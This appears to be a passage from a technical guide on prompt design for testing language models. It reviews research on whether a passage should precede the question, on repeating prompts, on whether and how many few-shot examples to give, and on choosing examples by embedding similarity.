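For questions about a passage, the evidence quite clearly favours putting the passage before the question. Published work had no standard order when Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, compared the two orders on nine models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B, and three datasets. Average accuracy was 49.9 percent with the passage first and 36.4 percent with the question first. GPT-J gained the most, going from 33.3 to 64.5 percent on questions that people had typed into Google. Putting the passage first lowered accuracy in two cases, with GPT-2 Large and GPT-J each losing about a point on a dataset of deliberately difficult questions.

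Shaier and colleagues did not establish why. Ok and Lee studied the same effect in multiple-choice reading tests, with these two orders:

```
Context: {context}
Question: {question}
Options: {options}
Among A to D, the answer is:
```

```
Question: {question}
Options: {options}
Context: {context}
Among A to D, the answer is:
```

Ok and Lee tested 21 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets. Accuracy averaged 69.26 percent when the context, the passage that contains the evidence, came before the question and 54.54 percent when it came after, a gap of 14.72 points. Every model did better on average with the context first. Ok and Lee compared the likelihoods each model assigned to the four option letters, so errors in extracting answers from free text cannot have caused the gap.

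### Three possible explanations

Models may handle the question-first order badly because their training data contains fewer prompts in that order. If instruction data were responsible, instruction-tuned models should have a larger accuracy gap between the two orders than their base models. In nine matched pairs the gaps were almost the same, 14.12 points for the tuned models and 14.70 for the base models. Ok and Lee also added up to five question-first examples to the prompt, which raised accuracy in that order by only 3.1 points. These results are evidence against instruction tuning as the cause. They are weaker evidence against pretraining, because both models in each pair share it and a handful of examples may not undo what a model learned from trillions of tokens.

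Forgetting does not explain the loss, because models can still recall the options when a long passage follows them. Ok and Lee asked models to repeat each option word for word, and the models did so correctly 94.7 percent of the time with the question first and 93.5 percent with the context first.

That leaves causal attention, which forces the model to encode the options without the passage when they come before it. If this is the cause, models without the restriction should show little or no gap. Ok and Lee compared several designs:

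| Design | Gap in points | Can it settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 models with causal attention | 14.7 | Yes |
| Flan-T5, which encodes the whole prompt in both directions | 2.3 | Yes, its larger versions score above 70 percent |
| BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, also bidirectional | about 0 | No, they score at or below chance in both orders |
| Dream, a 7B model that generates text by diffusion and can attend in both directions within a block | −0.4 and 1.5 | Yes, it scores 78 to 80 percent |
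| FalconMamba-7B, which processes text left to right without attention | 18.2 and 18.7 | Yes |

The paired figures are for base and instruction-tuned versions. Flan-T5 and Dream are the useful comparisons, because a model that answers at random will show no gap, whatever its design. FalconMamba's result suggests that the gap comes from processing text strictly from left to right, rather than from attention, which is just the usual way of doing so.

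Causal attention can't be the only reason position matters, though. RoBERTa attends in both directions, and in experiments by Mao and colleagues it still had a spread of 17.8 points on RTE after training. Many of the 45 positions they tested were awkward arrangements, so familiarity and grammar may well play a part in that spread.

### Why the last token does not repair the loss

It may seem that none of this should matter, since the token from which the model predicts its answer comes at the very end and can draw on everything. Ok and Lee's reply concerns the vectors for the options. With the context first, these depend on the context, the question and the options. With the question first, they depend only on the question and the options. In formal terms, with h_options for the question-first vectors,

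I(h_options ; context | question, options) = 0

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much information one thing contains about another. Once the question and options are known, the vectors for the options contain no further information about the passage.

Suppose the passage says that Anna sold her red bicycle and kept the blue one, the question asks which bicycle she still has, and "the blue one" is one of four options. If the passage comes first, the model can relate "the blue one" to the sentence about what Anna kept as it encodes that option. The last token then mainly has to find the option that fits best. If the passage comes last, the vector for "the blue one" contains no information about Anna's decision. The model then has to use the few tokens after the passage to compare all four options with the evidence, in one pass through its layers.

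The formula limits what the option vectors can contain, but this does not prove that the final answer must be worse. Ok and Lee acknowledge that an ideal model could do all the matching at the end. A passage that comes last can also draw on the question and options before it. The information is therefore still available in this order, but the models tested use it poorly.

How poorly models do with the question first depends on the model and task. In the 21 models, question-first accuracy was nearly the same as when Ok and Lee removed the passage, and they conclude that the models effectively ignored it. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with its thinking mode off, made some use of the passage even when the question came first. It scored 75.5 percent that way, compared with 66.4 percent with no passage and 87.4 percent with the passage first.

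### Interfering with the mechanism

Ok and Lee also changed the computation directly. These interventions are better evidence of cause than comparisons between designs, because the designs differ in many other ways.

| Intervention | Order | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the options drawing on the context | Context first | 69.3% | 42.5% |
| Replace the option vectors with those from a context-first run | Question first | 54.5% | 60.5% |
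| Repeat the options after the context | Question first | 54.5% | 62.8% |

Blocking attention from the options to the context lowered accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, far more than the 14.7 points lost by putting the question first. The size of the drop differed by model family. The Llama and Gemma models lost 6 to 16 points, in most cases within about 4 points of their loss with the question first, which is close to what the explanation predicts. The Qwen models lost 29 to 52 points, and several fell to near the 25 percent expected from guessing. They do much better than that with the question first, so the block must have disrupted something else in them as well.

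For the second intervention, Ok and Lee ran each item in both orders. In the middle and later layers of the question-first run, they replaced the vectors for the options with the corresponding vectors from the context-first run. The average gain was 6.0 points, and Qwen3-4B gained 16.6, but six of the 21 models got worse, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost 5.6 points. The replacement vectors also reflect a different position in the prompt, which may be why some models could not use them well.

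Of the three methods, only repeating the options can be done by changing the prompt alone. It raised accuracy for every model, by 8.2 points on average. Scores were still 6.5 points lower than with the plain context-first order, so it is a second choice for cases where the question has to come early.

Step-by-step reasoning cut the gap in the 21 models from 14.72 to 7.47 points. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so it can draw on the options and the passage together. But accuracy with the context first was only 58.1 percent under this method, and lower scores leave less room for a gap. Ok and Lee also list a limit of 16 output tokens for their experiments, which would allow very little reasoning. The result for Gemini 3 Flash is more convincing because accuracy rose in both orders, to 92.9 and 90.9 percent, while the gap shrank from 11.84 to 1.97 points.

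### Long passages and open answers

The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones. Ok and Lee attribute the difference to passage length, but the datasets differ in other ways. Gemini correctly answered 92.7 percent of the questions in one short-passage dataset without any passage, so a model that used the passage poorly would lose little accuracy there. A cleaner test would be to lengthen the passages in a single dataset without changing its questions.

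The effect also appears when there are no answer options. Ok and Lee had ten models write short answers to questions about Wikipedia passages and scored them by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. The average was 61.2 with the passage first and 49.5 with the question first. Without the passage it was 17.3, so the models used the passage in either order. When Ok and Lee added four passages that resembled the question but lacked the answer, as search results might, the scores fell to 39.9 and 24.7 respectively. The benefit of putting the question last ranged from 3 points for one model to 33 for another.

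The position of the evidence within the passage may also matter. In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed sentences from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and asked 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to choose the missing sentence from a list. The models made the most errors when the gap was near the start of the report, and fewer as it moved towards the end. A tester with several documents could therefore lower a model's score by always putting the important one first, even with the question in the right place.

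### Moving a general instruction

Reasoning models seem much less sensitive to the position of a general instruction. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They put an instruction to think step by step and box the final answer either before or after the problem. Scores changed by less than 2 points. They were usually slightly higher with the instruction after the problem, though some combinations of model and test scored higher with it before.

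Each score was an average over 64 runs, but repeating the whole experiment with identical settings could still change it by up to 1.4 points. Individual runs varied far more, from 20 to 43 percent for the smallest model on the 2024 problems. A tester who ran each order once could therefore easily mistake chance for an effect of position.

This result is compatible with the causal explanation. The instruction contains nothing that the model needs to compare with the problem, and the model would probably reason step by step without it. Its long reasoning can also draw on both the instruction and the problem. The experiment does show that a large effect for passages and options may not extend to every other part of a prompt. It would be more informative to test the same reasoning models on long passages, in both orders, with instructions that change what they have to look for.

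### Repeating the whole prompt

If the trouble is that early tokens cannot draw on later ones, a second copy of the prompt should help, because every token in it can draw on the entire first copy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They told the models not to reason. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly worsened them in none.

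The pattern of gains supports the causal explanation. In multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than after it. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gains did not come from length alone. The most dramatic gain was on a task that lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21.3 to 97.3 percent. With a single copy of the prompt, the model processes all the names before it reaches the request for a particular one. Leviathan and colleagues designed this task and one other to show the benefits of repetition, and the two account for 14 of the 70 combinations. Another 21 put the options first, which is unusual. The count of 47 is therefore higher than a tester using ordinary templates should expect.

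When the models reasoned step by step, repetition was significantly better in 5 of 28 combinations and significantly worse in 1, with no significant difference in the other 22. The threshold for significance was 10 percent, so chance alone would produce about three significant results in 28. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often begins by restating the request, which would make a second copy redundant.

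A later test found smaller and less consistent gains. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeating the full prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 66.9 to 68.5 percent. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.2 to 87.3 percent, but it fell from 62.5 to 60.3 percent on MMLU and from 27.8 to 27.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

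Repetition also doubles the memory needed for the prompt's keys and values and quadruples the attention computation, which grows with the square of the length. Widjaja and colleagues reduced both by repeating only the 15 percent of tokens that are hardest for the model to predict from the preceding text. A small added network uses the model's early layers to estimate which tokens these are. The original prompt is followed by an instruction to pay attention to the selected tokens, then by the tokens themselves. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 68.3 percent, almost the same as with full repetition, and its MMLU score rose slightly to 63.2. The method needs access to the model's internal vectors, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it.

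*Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) repeated only the question and found that performance improved with up to two or three readings, then declined. One suggested reason is that many copies act as examples of repetition, so the model starts repeating the question instead of answering it. Leviathan and colleagues, however, sometimes got much better results with three copies of the whole prompt than with two, mainly on the two tasks they designed themselves.

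### What developers advise

Developers' advice on long documents mostly agrees with these experiments. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends placing documents of 20,000 tokens or more near the top of the prompt, above the question, instructions and examples. It states that this improves performance across all models but gives no figure and describes no test. An earlier version said that questions at the end could improve responses "by up to 30% in tests", a figure that Willison (2024) quoted that August in *Long context prompting tips*. This figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show the average gain.

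In a guide from the time of Gemini 2.0, Google said only that a prompt with a single image, recording or document "might perform better" with that file before the text. According to Tabbit, a third-party site, Google's guidance for Gemini 3.1 also places questions after large amounts of data and introduces them with a phrase such as "Based on the preceding information". OpenAI's general help pages instead recommend putting instructions at the beginning. These recommendations don't really conflict for a short prompt, since a general instruction can come first and the specific question last. For a long document, Anthropic's advice would put both the instructions and the question after the document.

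The order can also affect cost. With prompt caching, a provider stores the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that begin with the same text. This works because, under causal attention, nothing later in the prompt can change that computation. If a tester asks many questions about one report, putting the report first is cheaper and probably more accurate. If the instructions stay the same and the documents change, putting the instructions first is cheaper because the provider can reuse their computation. The tester could then add a short reminder of the task after each document, using a few extra tokens.

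Sometimes the developer's software changes the order of the prompt. OpenAI notes that, starting with GPT-6.2, its Responses API places text from the top-level instructions field after the input. Anyone who wants instructions at the start, where caching can reuse them, has to send them as the first message of the input. The same test script may therefore produce a different order for GPT-6.2 than for an older model if it uses the instructions field. Before attributing a change in score to the newer model, the tester should send both models the instructions as an ordinary message in the same position.

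## Deciding whether to give examples, and how many

After settling the template and the order of its parts, the tester has to decide whether to put solved examples before the test item. Examples were usually worth including for GPT-3 in 2020, but often aren't for strong models from 2025 or 2026. These newer models still do much better with examples on some tasks.

### What an example can supply

An example can convey four things. In the film-review prompt, "Beautiful film" with the label "Positive" shows the format (a review, then a label), one of the permitted labels, the kind of input to expect, and the rule that connects inputs to labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much each one matters by disrupting them one at a time. They used six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice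 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt.

To remove the rule linking inputs to labels, researchers kept the examples' inputs and drew each label at random from the permitted set. Nearly all models lost between 0 and 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and the models generally still did better than with no examples.

With two possible labels, about half of all random labels will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tested examples in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice tasks, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J kept 97 percent of the improvement it got from correctly labeled examples. On classification tasks, its score fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above its zero-shot score.

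Damage to the other three parts often cost more:

| Change to the examples | What it removes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from an unrelated text collection replace the inputs | Kind of input | 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups |
| Random English words replace the labels | Set of labels | 5 to 16 points lower when the model has to produce the label |
| The prompt shows only inputs or only labels | Format of input and label pairs | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

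Min and colleagues found an exception to the second row when they scored the models in reverse, by checking which label made the input most probable. A model scored this way never has to produce a label, and replacing the labels with random words lowered its performance by at most 2 points.

These results support the view that examples mainly specify a task the model already knows. The finding that scores rose little beyond eight examples also supports this view, since a few examples are enough to show a format.

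There are some large exceptions to the averages. On a dataset of financial news, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels. Min and colleagues also cite a reply by Kim and colleagues (2022), who found that inverted labels substantially lowered classification scores. None of the tasks required a model to write a free-form answer. The result therefore doesn't justify careless labelling, but it does mean that an improvement from examples is weak evidence that the model learned a rule from them.

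### Written-out reasoning and strong models

For mathematics problems, testers have usually given examples with the reasoning written out, so that the model imitates the steps. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still helps in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They used instruction-tuned models, mainly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on GSM8K and the harder competition problems in MATH. In every prompt, with or without examples, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

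Much of the apparent advantage of giving examples on GSM8K came from the scoring. Common evaluation programs take the last number in the output as the answer. If a model puts its answer, 18, in the box and then mentions 7 days, the program may record 7. Models that had seen examples avoided this problem because they ended their answers in the expected way. When Cheng and colleagues scored the number in the box instead, zero-shot accuracy rose above all the earlier few-shot results.

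They then applied the corrected scoring throughout and compared seven ways of choosing eight examples. In most cases the examples left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or about three problems in a test of 1,319. Solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, made better examples than the traditional ones. In one setting, six of these solutions raised Qwen2.5-72B above its zero-shot score on MATH, but they brought no consistent advantage.

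Under the corrected scoring, examples still helped weaker and older models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the original Qwen-7B. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples, although it is far smaller than the two 7B models, so size is a poor guide to whether a model needs them. Newer models were probably trained on so much worked mathematics that eight more solutions add nothing.

Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", and this usually made little difference, especially for Qwen2.5-72B. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore the content of the examples. "Ignore" is too strong, because nearly all sets of retrieved examples gave lower scores on MATH than no examples did, and text that a model ignored could not lower its score.

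### How examples mislead reasoning models

Examples can hurt reasoning models much more. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested examples under favorable conditions. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a set of 114,000 solved ones, complete with long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Two of the five models tested had trained on R1's reasoning, so its style was familiar to them.

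Every model tested did worse with examples, and accuracy fell further as more were added. On the AIME 2025 problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 with three.

Length may account for part of this. An AIME example averaged about 7,000 tokens, so three would take up about 21,000 of the 32,000 tokens of context that Wang and colleagues allowed, leaving little room for the model's own reasoning. A single example leaves plenty of room, so the first drop probably has another cause.

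To locate the cause, Wang and colleagues split the model's output into a reasoning trace z and a final answer y. With test question x and examples D,

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Examples can distort the model's reasoning or the answer it draws from that reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

In the first, the model copies steps from a case that only looks similar. One example asked for two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, with the smallest possible difference. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each sum to around 18. The test problem concerned eight-digit numbers that use each of the same digits once and are divisible by 22. Such a number has to satisfy two conditions:

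- Its last digit must be even, so that 2 divides it.
- The sum of the digits in odd positions minus the sum of those in even positions must be a multiple of 11.

The model reused the two groups and derived that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18.

The conclusion is correct, although Wang and colleagues present this as a misapplied shortcut. The eight digits sum to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits sum to at least 10, so both sums are 18. The model's error was that it never required an even last digit. Without that condition, 4,608 numbers qualify instead of the correct 2,304. Because the borrowed step happened to be true, the incomplete argument may have looked finished.

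In the second kind of failure, the model does not apply a useful method shown in the example. One example listed every pair of neighbouring items in order to rule out forbidden pairs. The test problem involved a row of 16 chairs in which no chosen chair could have two chosen neighbours, so three in a row were forbidden. Listing the neighbours would have made this clear, but the model skipped that step and ruled out every adjacent pair, a much stricter condition. These cases show what the errors look like but not how common they are, and a model might make some of them without any example.

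A partial remedy is to let the model reason with the example in view, then remove the example before it writes the answer. This did better than an ordinary one-example prompt but worse than no example. Wang and colleagues had better results with a longer procedure. The model compares the example question with the test question, extracts useful strategies from the example's solution, and then solves the test problem without seeing that solution. This raised an R1-distilled 7B model's score on AIME 2025 from 42.0 to 48.0 percent. However, taking the majority answer of three zero-shot attempts gave 46.7 percent, so most of the gain could have come from the extra computation.

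### Tasks on which examples still help

Models have trained heavily on mathematics. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) built a task whose content no model can know in advance. In one version, they assign 16 fruits at random to the cells of a four-by-four grid. The prompt lists 48 to 80 fruit names in the order a random walk visits them, one cell at a time, but never shows the grid. Six solved pairs follow, each naming a fruit and the fruit two cells to its right, and the model has to complete a seventh pair.

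Here "one example" means a whole puzzle of this kind, with its answer and the fruits in new places. The zero-shot prompt already contains six solved pairs, so it would count as few-shot by most definitions. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, both in Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and in recent commercial models. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80 percent with 32 examples, even though Matsutani and colleagues had turned its reasoning off and limited its output to 16 tokens.

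Much of the improvement came from a shortcut. No fruit appears in two pairs, so the six pairs and the seventh question rule out 13 of the 16 fruits. A model that learns from the examples only that fruits don't repeat can guess among the remaining three and be right a third of the time. Matsutani and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from this shortcut by shuffling the walk in the test puzzle, which destroys the information about the grid. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before. The commercial models did clearly worse, so they must have been using the grid too.

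Replacing the answers in the examples with random fruits substantially lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy. Min and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary classification, but this difference is expected because the prompt is the only source of the rules here. Random answers also break the pattern behind the shortcut, so the drop doesn't prove that the models were learning to navigate the grid.

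*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) reports a milder case. Five open models assigned texts from three English collections and one collection of Slovene textbooks to school grades or other reading levels. The average agreement between the models' ranking of the texts and the official levels, where 1 is perfect, was 0.603 with no examples, 0.646 with one per level, 0.640 with two and 0.634 with three. Even one example per level can be a lot of text, since the Slovene collection has 13 levels.

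The first example raised the rank correlation by 0.080 when the model answered directly, but by only 0.016 when a model trained to reason did so before answering. Reasoning raised the correlation more than any number of examples did, with an average gain of 0.136 over direct answers from the same models. The smaller figures may be unreliable, because the correlation on one collection changed by 0.122 when Thieffry and Martinc repeated one configuration on different hardware.

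The share of texts assigned to exactly the right level kept rising up to three examples per level, even after the ranking had stopped improving. A model may correctly rank two texts by difficulty but still misplace a particular school system's boundary between grades 5 and 6. Each added example shows the level that system assigns to another text.

As examples were added, the rank correlation rose from 0.553 to 0.642 on the collection with the shortest texts but fell from 0.797 to 0.751 on the one with the longest. For about a quarter of the long texts, at least one prompt was so long that the software cut off part of the text to be rated. Some of the decline may therefore reflect missing text rather than a harmful effect of the examples.

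Some tasks may require more information than a prompt can easily hold. *PhysFieldBench* (Ma, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify the process or condition that produced an image of a physical field, such as the air flow around a car. A score of 0 matches guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy. The best model without examples, GPT-5.5, scored 29.3, equivalent to 65 percent correct on a two-choice question. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 250 labelled cases for each of 18 tasks raised its score on those tasks from −8.1 to 58.2, so the images evidently contain learnable information. But the trained model scored only 16.2 on six tasks left out of the training. If thousands of labelled cases teach a model so little about related tasks, two or three examples in a prompt are unlikely to supply the missing knowledge.

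### A procedure for deciding

These results suggest starting from whatever the model lacks:

1. With an instruction-tuned or reasoning model, start from zero-shot. State the permitted labels and the form of the answer in the instruction. With a base model or an older, weaker one, start with a few examples, because it may not recognise the task without them.
2. Read a sample of the failures and separate unreadable answers from wrong ones. If the answers are correct but in the wrong form, repair the instruction or the program that extracts them. If that fails, one short example of the format should be enough. For a reasoning model it is probably safer to leave out any written reasoning, which the model might copy.
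3. If the model understands the task but draws the lines between labels in the wrong places, try one example per label. This is most likely to pay off when the model answers directly.
4. If the task depends on a rule or convention that the model can't have met in training, try 2, 4, 8 and more examples, and stop when the score levels off. Giving the examples random labels is a useful check here. If the score stays the same, the model is not learning the rule from them.

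The decision should then rest on a test with held-out items, which are labelled items used neither as examples nor to choose how many examples to show. The tester should run the prompts with and without examples on the same items and count only the items that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 300 items, adding examples corrects 27 answers and spoils 12, a net gain of 15 items, or 5 percentage points. If the examples made no real difference, each of those 39 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the net result would have a standard deviation of √39, or about 6 items. A net gain of 15 is more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the examples had corrected 27 answers and spoiled 21, the net gain of 6 could easily be chance.

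A single comparison of zero-shot and few-shot prompts tests only one set of examples, and another set may do better or worse, so the tester should repeat the comparison with several sets. If the examples give no clear advantage, zero-shot is the better choice, because each example makes every call cost more.

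## Retrieving examples by embedding similarity

Picking examples at random from the example pool can lower a model's accuracy. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, gave GPT-3 five random sets of examples for the film reviews of SST-2. Four sets led to accuracies between 93.9 and 95.8 percent, and the fifth to 86.9 percent. Their alternative, KATE, selects the examples in the pool that are most similar to each test item. Nearest-neighbour retrieval of this kind is now common, and *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a version of it by default.

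### The procedure

The method measures similarity between embeddings. An encoder, which is usually a much smaller model than the one under test, turns each text into a vector. It typically does this by computing a vector for every token and averaging them. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Collect a pool of inputs with correct answers, and remove any that also appear in the test set.
2. Run every input in the pool through the encoder and store the vectors. This only has to happen once.
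3. Run the test item through the same encoder.
4. Compute the similarity between the test item's vector and each stored vector.
5. Take the k pool cases with the highest similarity.
6. Insert them into the template with their answers, add the test item, and send the prompt to the model.

The encoder and the model under test are separate programs, so the method also works with a commercial model that accepts only text.

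The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some testers instead use Euclidean distance, the length of u − v, and choose the examples with the smallest distances. If all vectors have length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so both measures give the same ranking.

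### A worked example

Suppose that the test item is "The acting is never dull", a positive review, and that the encoder gives it the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has a clear meaning. In this invented case, the first entry stands for acting, the second for dullness and the third for music. The pool contains four reviews:

| Review | Label | Vector | Cosine | Distance |
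|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The acting gets dull." | Negative | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| B. "Superb acting." | Positive | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| C. "The soundtrack is dull." | Negative | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 1.13 |
| D. "Dull, dull, dull, even the acting." | Negative | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.80 | 0.63 |

All the vectors have length one, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching components. For A it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

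The nearest neighbour, review A, has the opposite label to the test item. The two share a topic and most of their words, but "never" reverses the verdict, and this encoder gives that word little weight. With k = 2, B and D tie for second place, and if the program picks D, both examples are negative. With k = 3, two of the three examples are negative, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. A language model that sees the same three examples may still answer correctly, because it also processes the word "never".

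The choice between cosine similarity and distance matters when vectors differ in length. If A's vector were doubled to (1.2, 1.6, 0), its cosine similarity would still be 0.96, but its distance would rise to 1.08 and A would rank behind B and D by distance.

### KATE's results with GPT-3

Liu and colleagues first tested whether an example's distance from the question affects accuracy. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, GPT-3 answered 46.0 percent correctly with the ten nearest examples and 31.0 percent with the ten farthest. A comparison with random examples is more useful, because nobody would deliberately choose the farthest ones.

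The sentiment experiment used examples from SST-2 to prompt GPT-3 on 25,000 IMDB reviews, with three examples per prompt. Another version left out GPT-3 and used the majority label of the retrieved neighbours as the answer.

| Method | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, random examples | 87.95 (± 2.74) |
| GPT-3, neighbours from a general encoder | 91.99 |
| GPT-3, neighbours from an encoder tuned for sentiment | 93.43 |
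| Majority label, general encoder | 50.20 |
| Majority label, encoder tuned for sentiment | 92.46 |

With the general encoder, RoBERTa-large, the neighbours' labels predicted the answer no better than chance, yet these examples still helped GPT-3, so the benefit must have come from something other than a hint about the answer. The sentiment-tuned encoder had already learned most of the task from the 67,000 labelled reviews in SST-2. Its neighbours' labels alone were right 92.46 percent of the time, and GPT-3 added about one percentage point.

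The deviation of 2.74 points suggests a flaw in the random baseline. If each of the 25,000 reviews had its own random examples, the effects of good and bad examples would average out, and repeated runs would differ by only about 0.2 points. Each run therefore probably used one random set for all the reviews. KATE differs from such a baseline both in choosing examples similar to the test item and in changing them from item to item. A better baseline would draw new random examples for every item.

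Liu and colleagues also tested three sets of factual questions. The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, random examples | 28.6 | 41.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3, neighbours from a general encoder | 40.0 | 47.7 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3, neighbours from an encoder tuned on sentence pairs | 41.6 | 50.2 | 62.4 |
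| Neighbour's answer alone, general encoder | 24.0 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

In another task, ToTTo, the model describes highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table in a sentence. With two retrieved examples, GPT-3's score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, rose from 28.4 to 40.3. The paper's abstract gives the gains as 41.9 percent on ToTTo and 45.5 percent on Natural Questions. These are relative gains, equivalent to 11.9 BLEU points and 13.0 percentage points.

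Two cases suggest how the neighbours helped. For a table of a basketball player's college statistics, retrieval found sentences that list other players' points, rebounds and assists per game, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence of the same form. With random examples, its output included a made-up senior year at the University of Texas. The other case was a question about where the Dewey decimal system came from. With random examples, GPT-3's answer was "the library of Congress". Retrieval supplied questions about the origins of other things, some of which had people as answers, and GPT-3 gave the correct answer, Melvil Dewey.

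### Results with newer models

Retrieval also helped most of the models from 2024 and early 2025 that Kweon and colleagues tested. For comparison, they drew random examples separately for each item. Eight nearest neighbours beat eight random examples in 35 of 36 comparisons across six Llama and Qwen models and six datasets. The largest gain was 23.5 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With five examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini gained between 0.9 and 7.3 points.

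*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) found a much smaller effect when it asked four open models from 2026 whether German tweets amount to criminal defamation. The scores below are macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two labels and has a maximum of 1. Each score is a mean over four versions of the instruction. Prompts that include examples have eight each.

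| Model | No examples | Random | BM25 (word overlap) | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.709 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.532 | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.551 | 0.595 | 0.583 | 0.579 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.240 | 0.388 | 0.430 | 0.438 |

Adding examples improved every model, but only EuroLLM, the weakest, gained much from choosing them by similarity. This may be because two tweets with the same insult can fall on different sides of a legal threshold. Gnadt and colleagues also put four examples of each label in every prompt, which may also have limited the gain because the model could not use the most common label among the retrieved examples as a clue.

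For Gemma-4 26B, a fixed set of examples did better than any retrieval method. Gnadt and colleagues tried 30 random sets of eight examples on 300 tweets and kept the best, which scored 0.754, against 0.733 for the best retrieval set-up. They took the 300 tweets from the labelled data they also used for the final scores, so part of this lead probably comes from selection. A fixed set also makes better use of prompt caching, since retrieved examples differ for every item.

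None of these experiments shows what retrieval does for a strong reasoning model. Gnadt and colleagues turned thinking off in the open models they tested. They also ran GPT-5.5, which scored 0.440 with a minimal instruction and no examples and 0.716 with detailed instructions and retrieved examples. Both the instructions and the examples changed, so the improvement can't be credited to retrieval.

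### Encoder, text, k and pool size

Whether retrieval helps or hurts can depend on the encoder. On TriviaQA, examples retrieved with a general encoder did slightly worse than random ones, while those retrieved with an encoder tuned on sentence pairs did better. The tuning trained the encoder to judge whether one sentence follows from another and how similar two sentences are, which is useful for matching questions. On the other tasks, the same tuning lowered the score, from 40.3 to 38.1 on ToTTo and from 91.99 to 90.20 on IMDB.

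A tester can compare encoders without calling the language model by finding each case's nearest neighbours in the rest of the pool and counting how often they share its label. This check can narrow the choice of encoder, but the final choice should depend on the language model's results on held-out items, because neighbours with uninformative labels still helped GPT-3 on IMDB.

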